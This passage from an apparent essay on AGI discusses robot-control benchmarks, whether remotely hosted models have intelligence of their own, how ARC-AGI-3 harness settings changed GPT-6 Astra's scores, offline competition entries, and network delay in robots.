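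Scores also depend heavily on the test. *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026) gave the general-purpose robot model π0.5 the same small amount of extra training for two sets of simulated tasks. The model averaged 96.9% on LIBERO, an older benchmark, and 41.4% on RoboCasa's kitchen tasks. The LIBERO score alone would give a very misleading impression of how ready the model was for housework.

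Robot models such as π0.5 learn from recorded demonstrations of robots at work. In *OpenRUA*, Chu, Barr and colleagues (2026) instead gave Claude Code, a general coding agent running Claude Opus 5, access to a simulated robot through ROS 2, the standard software engineers use to read a robot's sensors and move its joints. Claude got documentation and a few basic tools but no demonstrations and no practice. It saved camera images as files, wrote programs to measure distances in them, and wrote more programs to move the arm.

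Claude succeeded in 99% of 700 trials on CaP-Bench, a set of seven tasks such as stacking blocks and passing an object between two arms. Programs written by human experts averaged 82.6%. Claude also succeeded in 87% of trials on LIBERO-PRO, a version of LIBERO that changes the positions of objects or the task itself. π0, the predecessor of π0.5, scored over 90% on the original LIBERO but 0% on the changed version. In one trial Claude knocked over a bottle of ketchup, noticed from the gap between the robot's fingers that it had missed, measured how the bottle was lying, and picked it up at the new angle.

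Chu and colleagues also tested it on RoboCasa365's multi-step kitchen tasks. Some of these belong to types that appear in the benchmark's training set, and others belong to types that the benchmark holds back:

| System | Types in the training set | Types held back |
|---|---|---|
| RLDX-1, a trained robot model | 21.3% | 5.0% |
| Coding agent with GPT-5.5 that directs RLDX-1 | 61.0% | 13.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, with no robot training | 26.3% | 28.1% |

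Robot experience clearly helped on familiar types of task, but most of the benefit disappeared on unfamiliar ones. Claude, which had no such experience, did about equally badly on both. The highest score on unfamiliar types, 42.1%, came from a version of the robot model GR00T N1.5 with prior robot experience.

These results are fairly strong evidence that a system can learn to control a body without having learned through one, but weaker evidence about real homes. The simulation paused while Claude was thinking, so its reasoning took up no simulated time, and the simulated cameras had none of the faults of real ones. Chu and colleagues say that a physical robot would need separate safety controls, since some of the programs would have driven the arm into the table.

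Practice can still make a large difference on some tasks. *PyRUA-REAL* (2026) compares robot-control programs before and after a round of improvement, on simulated layouts new to both versions. Success at stacking bowls rose from 0% to 86.4%, and at fastening screws from 9.1% to 81.8%. Making toast stayed at 28.9%, and putting away a laptop and headphones stayed at 0%. A person who could fasten screws reliably but never put away headphones would be very unusual, but for these programs, success at one task is weak evidence of success at another.

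Unfamiliar homes remain difficult for AI models. *HomeLoop* (2026) tests models that run a simulated household with a robot and connected appliances. It tested Gemma, an open-weight model from Google, in ten homes other than the main test house, using 174 combinations of home and task that a scripted program could complete. Gemma succeeded in 42.0% of them, compared with the 60.3% predicted from its results in the main house. Of the 11 tasks it could do in the main house, it failed nine in at least one of the new homes. Since Wozniak's test takes place in a stranger's house, the 42.0% figure is the relevant one.

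### Which failures count against intelligence

A robot can fail because of its body or because of the system that controls it. Chu and colleagues examined 413 of Claude's failures and assigned each a main cause:

- In 98, the task's rules were unstated or contradicted the instructions. For example, Claude opened some drawers by 62 to 136 millimetres when the hidden standard was more than 140.
- In 140, it ran out of time or attempts while dealing with undocumented behaviour of the machine, such as a freezer door that swung shut.
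- In 75, the object or the force needed was beyond the robot's limits.
- In 100, Claude made a mistake in perception, control or waiting.

The last group of failures is evidence about Claude's intelligence. Claude sometimes let go of an object before the arm had arrived, and it sometimes failed to look for something outside the camera's view. Failures caused by a gripper that can't open wide enough, or by a rule about drawers that Claude wasn't told, are not evidence of this kind. The freezer door is harder to classify. Nobody had told Claude that it swings shut, but an adult who saw this happen once would prop it open.

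Models can perform very differently with the same robot. On a set of longer LIBERO-PRO tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 75.0% of trials, Opus 5 in 72.5% and GPT-6 Astra in 69.0%, while the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 24.0%. Astra used a different coding agent, so its slightly lower score may not mean much. Since the robot was the same, the gap between Sonnet and Opus must come from how well they perceived, planned and corrected themselves. A test that includes a body can therefore separate the mind from its actuators, as Hendrycks and colleagues want, as long as every system gets the same body.

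Written and visual tests of physical reasoning do not use robots. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 0 of 2 points for visual reasoning, which covers the suitcase zip and turning and folding shapes in the mind, and 1 of 4 points for visual working memory. *EmbodiedMind* (2026) reports an average of 70.02% over 18 benchmarks for a small model trained for embodied tasks. The figure is hard to interpret because four of the benchmarks test general abilities such as reading text in pictures. *Plan-Bench* (2026) argues that existing tests rarely cover the reasoning and planning that a physical environment demands, and it tests spatial cognition, temporal reasoning and multi-step planning separately.

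Physical reasoning has the best claim of the four to be a defining condition of general intelligence. A paralysed adult has it, a remote worker uses it, and a system could show it over the telephone. The most telling failure in *HomeLoop* was that Gemma switched off the stove while a resident was cooking, in seven of the eight new homes where the testers tried the stove task. This mistake had little to do with the robot's hands. Gemma is much weaker than the leading models, so this is not evidence about Astra or Claude. But a system that regularly made this mistake would fall short of ordinary human judgement, even if its only connection to the kitchen was a switch.

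## Whether dependence on remote computers and supporting software matters

When Claude Opus 5 directed a simulated robot arm, the model ran in a data centre, and losing the connection would have stopped the arm. Some people conclude that such a robot has no general intelligence of its own, and that the same is true of a chatbot that fails when a phone loses its signal.

The argument goes roughly like this:

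1. Without its connection, the robot can't do anything intelligent.
2. A thing that needs outside help to do something does not really have the ability to do it.
3. So a system that works over a network has no general intelligence of its own.

The first premise is about the robot, but the conclusion is about the whole system, including the servers. Cutting the connection doesn't stop the servers from computing. A client who hangs up on an accountant loses the advice, but the accountant still knows how to do accounts. At most, the argument shows that the robot's body is not intelligent without the servers, which hardly anyone would dispute.

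The second premise would also disqualify people. A patient on a ventilator would soon lose consciousness if someone unplugged it, yet nobody thinks she is less intelligent for needing it. A defender of the argument could reply that the ventilator only keeps her brain alive, while the server does the robot's thinking. That difference is real, but it suggests that the intelligence is in the data centre rather than absent.

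### Where a remote system's intelligence is

In Dennett's short story *Where Am I?* (1978), the Pentagon sends him to recover a warhead buried deep under Tulsa, Oklahoma. The warhead's radiation harms only brain tissue, so surgeons first remove his brain, keep it alive in a vat in Houston and connect it to his body by radio. He looks at his brain through the glass and can't persuade himself that he is in the vat. In the tunnel under Tulsa, the radio links fail one after another, starting with his hearing. When he has lost all contact with his body, he finds himself in Houston, unable to see or move.

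Dennett can still think after the links fail, and he carries on as before when technicians later connect him to a new body. Losing the connection made his old body in the tunnel useless without making him any less intelligent. Similarly, a robot may go limp when its network fails without the system that controls it becoming any less intelligent.

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers draw the boundary of the mind more widely in *The Extended Mind* (1998). Their character Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to remember. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook, as other people recall it from memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because he always carries it, can consult it easily and trusts what he finds in it. They say it only has to be there usually when he needs it. Someone could take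 it away, but brains also temporarily lose abilities through sleep or drink.

By this standard, a remote server could be part of a robot's mind if the connection was dependable. Critics such as Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that something doesn't become part of the thinking just because it is connected to a thinker, in the same way that a pencil doesn't do arithmetic just because a mathematician uses it.

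This dispute makes little difference to whether a remote system can be AGI, because both views allow for intelligence somewhere in the arrangement. On Clark and Chalmers's view, the robot and the servers together form one intelligent system, while on their critics' view, the intelligence is in the data centre and the robot is its tool.

### What the owner of the computers controls

Dependence on a host does create other problems, most obviously that the host can switch the system off. Moxie, a companion robot for children that cost about $800, needed a cloud service run by its maker, Embodied, to hold a conversation. When Embodied ran out of money at the end of 2024, it warned owners that their robots would soon stop working. The company later released software that let owners run the service on a computer at home. The service still ran outside the robot, so the families' problem had been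 the company's control of it, not its location.

A host can also change a system without changing its name. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. In their first results, accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton then pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime. The March version almost always answered yes and the June version almost always answered no, so neither could reliably tell whether a number was prime. The update had changed the model's usual answer, which looked like a loss of ability. Anyone who claims that a hosted system is AGI should therefore give the version and the date.

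Such changes also make results hard to reproduce. In March 2023, OpenAI gave a few days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a programming model that about a hundred academic papers had used. It restored access for researchers after they complained. Without that access, nobody could have checked the papers' results, though the model's capability when they were written would have been the same. Reproducibility is a condition of testing, and a host could meet it by keeping old versions available to researchers.

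A host can also run many copies of a model at once, which greatly increases throughput but doesn't make any one copy more intelligent. It can, however, make mistakes more serious. A model that confuses two drugs could endanger customers in every pharmacy that uses it, whereas a pharmacist who confuses them endangers only her own customers. The same risk exists without remote hosting, because people can copy open-weight models and run them locally. But with remote hosting, one company can fix or break all the copies at once.

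Hendrycks and colleagues treat independence from a host as separate from AGI. They define "Self-Sustaining AI" as AI that can operate on its own indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence. Their AGI score includes none of these abilities, so a system could score 100% while a company paid for its electricity. The ability to survive without a host is worrying in a program, but it is poor evidence of general intelligence, since some computer worms have spread from machine to machine for years without being able to do anything else.

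### How a forgetful harness lowered scores

A hosted model also depends on its harness, the software that supports it. Published results on ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games, have varied greatly with the harness used.

The scoring explains part of this. As *Schema* (2026) sets it out, each level's weight is its own number divided by the sum of all the level numbers in the game. An agent that completes the first *k* levels scores

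$$\min\left(w_1 + \dots + w_k,\ \ w_1 e_1 + \dots + w_k e_k\right)$$

where each *w* is the weight of a level and each *e* is the agent's efficiency on it. To find the efficiency, testers divide the number of actions in the human baseline by the number the agent took, square the result and cap it at 1.15. The baseline comes from people playing the game for the first time. Later levels count for more, and the square makes wasted actions expensive. In a game with six levels, the level numbers add up to 21. An agent that matches the human baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/21, or about 29%. An agent that finishes all six but takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores only 25%.

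An agent that has forgotten what a switch does must press it again to find out, and under this rule each extra press lowers its score. OpenAI believed that forgetting was lowering the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra. Sol had helped solve open problems in mathematics but scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) blamed two features of the official harness for lowering Sol's scores. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving Sol with its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them. It also deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, which eventually removed Sol's early moves as well. OpenAI replaced these features with two settings from its own products. One keeps the reasoning between actions, and the other, compaction,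 summarises a long record instead of cutting off the beginning.

Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it generated about a sixth as many tokens because it no longer had to work out the game again before each move. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol completed all six with the new settings. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

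OpenAI ran this test on its own model, using games that anyone can study in advance. But it compared the same model on the same games, so the improvement is hard to explain except by the settings.

### Astra's two scores

When Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it on 55 unpublished games, called the semi-private set. ARC Prize ran the model in two harnesses and at several levels of reasoning effort, which control how much it thinks before it acts. The standard harness kept only Astra's own notes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserved the model's hidden reasoning and compacted long conversations. The costs below are rounded to the nearest $100.

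| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

Astra cost less to run at higher effort, although greater effort usually costs more. It found better moves, so it finished the games in fewer actions and made fewer requests. The adapter was cheaper for a similar reason. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that in the cases both harnesses solved, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.66 times as fast.

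Changing the reasoning effort shifted the score by 24 points with the standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter. TNW reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with reasoning effort set to none. At that setting there should be little or no hidden reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain probably comes from how the adapter keeps the conversation itself.

The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% may also exaggerate how poorly Astra played with the standard harness. An agent that completed every level but took about 26% more actions than the human baseline would score 62.7%. An agent that failed to finish the later levels could get the same score, so the score alone doesn't show how often Astra got stuck.

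### Which score to believe

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the 99.9% score in its summary of the model's achievements. Many people, including TNW in its own earlier coverage, then compared this score with Sol's 7.8%, but the two came from different harnesses. With the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still an enormous improvement.

The case for the standard score is that every model gets the same simple interface, so developers can't tune it to hide a weakness and readers can compare models from different companies. It also tests whether a model can decide for itself what to write down, which matters because notes help only if they contain the right information.

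The case for the adapter score is that customers can use Astra with these settings, and OpenAI recommends them to developers. The human testers also kept their memories between moves. Asking Astra to play without its earlier reasoning is rather like asking a chess player to leave the room after every move and rely on a note when she comes back. Her results would depend on how good her notes were and would underestimate how well she plays.

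According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet rules out harnesses that are custom-made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but allows general-purpose settings available to all of a provider's customers. He concedes that different settings for different providers create "a potential parity issue", but thinks this is acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

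This is a sensible line, because a harness that contained the rules of each game would give Astra the answers, while one that only stores what Astra has seen adds no knowledge of the games. For a claim of general intelligence, the same harness should also be used for every task the claim covers. If engineers write a new one for each test, some of the breadth comes from the engineers. Nvidia, for example, built a harness with which Claude Opus 5 cleared every level, although the model had scored 30.2% in the official test. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) lists Nvidia's system among those tested on the public games, which its developers could see in advance.

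Astra's 99.9% is therefore the better evidence of what it can do as a system, while the 62.7% is better for comparing it with other models. TNW objects that OpenAI is selling a model, whereas "an assembled system" scored the 99.9%. The objection is a little misleading, because the adapter uses documented features that any developer can call. But part of the assembled system stays on OpenAI's servers. The harness passes hidden reasoning back and forth but can't read it, so an outsider can repeat the test without being able to inspect everything Astra retained.

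Neither score establishes that Astra is AGI. Mike Knoop, ARC Prize's other co-founder, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The foundation decided to publish results from both harnesses in future.

The December results show why both are useful. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the following figures:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
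| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon score about 20 points apart on the standard harness but nearly the same with adapters. Scores with adapters are so close to the maximum that they no longer distinguish the strongest systems. Scores on the standard harness still do, and Fable scores higher than GPT-6.2 Astra there. A company that wanted to call its model the best at ARC-AGI-3 would have a reason to prefer the harness on which its model ranks higher.

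### A competition without the internet

The annual ARC Prize competition has stricter rules. It does not allow internet access during the evaluation, which excludes any entry that sends questions to GPT or Claude. Entrants must also publish their code before they receive their official private scores. For ARC-AGI-3, each entry gets a single graphics processor for nine hours.

These rules solve problems of testing and do not imply that only a local system can be intelligent. A company that hosts a model could in principle record the secret games testers send it, while an entry that runs offline can't transmit them. Other researchers can also run the winning program again, and its author can't change or withdraw the copies they have downloaded.

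Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56%, according to Faisal. It had also won the first interim prize in June with an entry called "The Duck", in which a small open-source model turned each game into a programming problem. According to ARC Prize, the program converted the state of the game into Python variables. The model then repeatedly wrote code, ran it, took an action and looked at the result.

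The winning score is slightly higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% with the standard harness, but the two are not directly comparable because the competition uses a different set of secret games and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes its entries as "purpose-built". Chollet would not let a hosted model use a harness built for the benchmark. The result is still good evidence that a system can learn unfamiliar games without a data centre.

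The offline systems also needed plenty of supporting software. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. It ran an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, inside Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents. The model tested ideas about a game with short bursts of actions, then saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful programs in files it could consult after its context had filled up. Like Otto, the system kept much of its memory in external records, but all of it was on the same machine.

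Running offline limited the choice of model. Frieder's model has 176 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, which would take up about 352 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each. Entries for ARC-AGI-2, an older set of grid puzzles, run on four processors with 24 gigabytes of memory each, or 96 gigabytes in all. Frieder therefore removed some of the model's specialised parts, stored many of the remaining parameters in three bits each, and retrained the compressed model to limit the damage.

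The time limit matters too. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) calculates that a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, can generate about 490 tokens per second on those four processors, or 21 million in the twelve hours allowed. That is about 62,000 tokens for each of the roughly 340 puzzle inputs, enough for one long attempt but not a second of the same length, even though the rules allow two. In a data centre, the same model could have time for both attempts and might score better without having learned anything.

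Despite these limits, the entrant Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 competition with 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Faisal also mentions a model with only 76 million parameters that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. It was trained from scratch and is probably useless for anything but these puzzles. This model would meet a requirement that general intelligence not depend on a server, while Astra would fail it, which suggests that the requirement has little to do with breadth.

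### Network delay in robots

Remote hosting causes more trouble for robots than for systems that solve puzzles, because a robot's surroundings can change while it waits for an answer. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a data centre 1,000 kilometres away adds at least 10 milliseconds to every exchange. Real connections take longer, and Popoca Moran and colleagues measured a delay of 42 milliseconds to OpenAI's servers. Wireless links and busy networks add more, and the delay can vary from moment to moment.

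A model's computation often takes longer than sending data to and from a remote computer. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), who introduced the robot model π0, reported that it took 73 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card to turn camera images into movements. Running the model on a nearby computer instead of on the robot added 13 milliseconds for the wireless link.

Engineers usually divide the work according to how long each part can wait:

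| Job | Where it usually runs | How often it must act | If the connection fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling motors, keeping balance | On the robot | Every few milliseconds | Carries on |
| Choosing the next movements | On the robot, nearby or remotely | Several times a second | If remote, stops when the last instructions run out |
| Understanding requests, making plans | Often remotely | Every few seconds or less often | If remote, stops |

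Google DeepMind's first Gemini Robotics model, from March 2025, ran partly in a data centre and partly on the robot. A large network in the data centre interpreted the scene and produced an output in less than 160 milliseconds. A smaller network on the robot turned each output into detailed movements. The whole process took about 250 milliseconds, but each output covered several movements, so the robot could still adjust its position 50 times a second.

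Sending movements in batches lets the robot move smoothly despite the delay, but the robot is still acting on a picture that is at least a quarter of a second old. A dropped object falls about 31 centimetres in that time. The delay hardly matters for folding a shirt, which stays where it is, but a robot reaching for a falling cup would close its gripper well above it.

When the connection fails, the robot finishes its current batch of instructions and has no new ones. An arm over a table can hold still until the connection returns, but a humanoid robot in mid-step can't, so it has to control its balance locally. A drone typically hovers, lands or flies back to where it started. These responses don't complete the task, but they prevent a lost signal from causing an accident.

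Some tasks need even more independence. A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, so nobody on Earth can steer a rover around a rock that has just come into view. NASA's Perseverance rover therefore plots much of its own route, while people on Earth choose its destinations.

Self-driving cars mostly work in the same way. Waymo's cars drive using onboard computers but can request advice from remote staff. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, the cars handled more than 7,000 dead traffic lights in a day, but many stopped and blocked traffic. Waymo said the cars could treat a dead light as a four-way stop but sometimes requested confirmation, and so many did so at once that the answers came late. The cars stopped partly because they were too cautious, which is a fault in judgement, and partly because there were too few staff to answer them.

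Developers can also put the whole model on the robot. Google DeepMind did this in June 2025 with Gemini Robotics On-Device, which it recommended for places with a poor connection or none. The hybrid version, which needed a network, remained more capable.

### When hosting changes what a system can do

Whether remote hosting matters for a task depends mainly on the deadline. A cup that falls from a counter one metre high hits the floor after about 0.45 seconds. If a robot needs 0.35 seconds to notice the cup, decide what to do and get its hand underneath, a network delay of 0.04 seconds still leaves it time to catch the cup. A delay of 0.25 seconds does not, so remote hosting has then removed an ability the robot would otherwise have. If the robot needed half a second even without a network, it would miss the cup wherever its model ran. Someone asking the robot for a shopping list wouldn't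 notice either delay.

In September 2001, surgeons in New York removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg by controlling a robot across the Atlantic. The delay averaged about 155 milliseconds, and the surgeons had estimated that they could work safely with up to about 330. The distance was an inconvenience because it required an expensive dedicated line, but with a delay of a full second they could not have operated safely.

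The effect of an unreliable connection on a long task depends on what the robot is doing when the signal drops. A robot that loses its signal for ten seconds every hour will take slightly longer to tidy a kitchen. But if it is carrying a pan of hot oil when the signal drops, it must be able to put the pan down safely without the remote computer.

Remote hosting can also extend what a system can do, since a data centre can hold a larger model and run it for longer on each problem. A rule that AGI must run locally would therefore exclude some abilities along with the delays. The rule would also need to specify how close the computers must be. For example, a family could move their robot's model from a data centre to computers in the cellar, connected to the robot by Wi-Fi. If the model and its speed stayed the same, the robot would react a few hundredths of a second sooner and would keep working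 when the internet was down. The family could also decide when to update it, but the move would not improve its ability to plan tasks such as making dinner.
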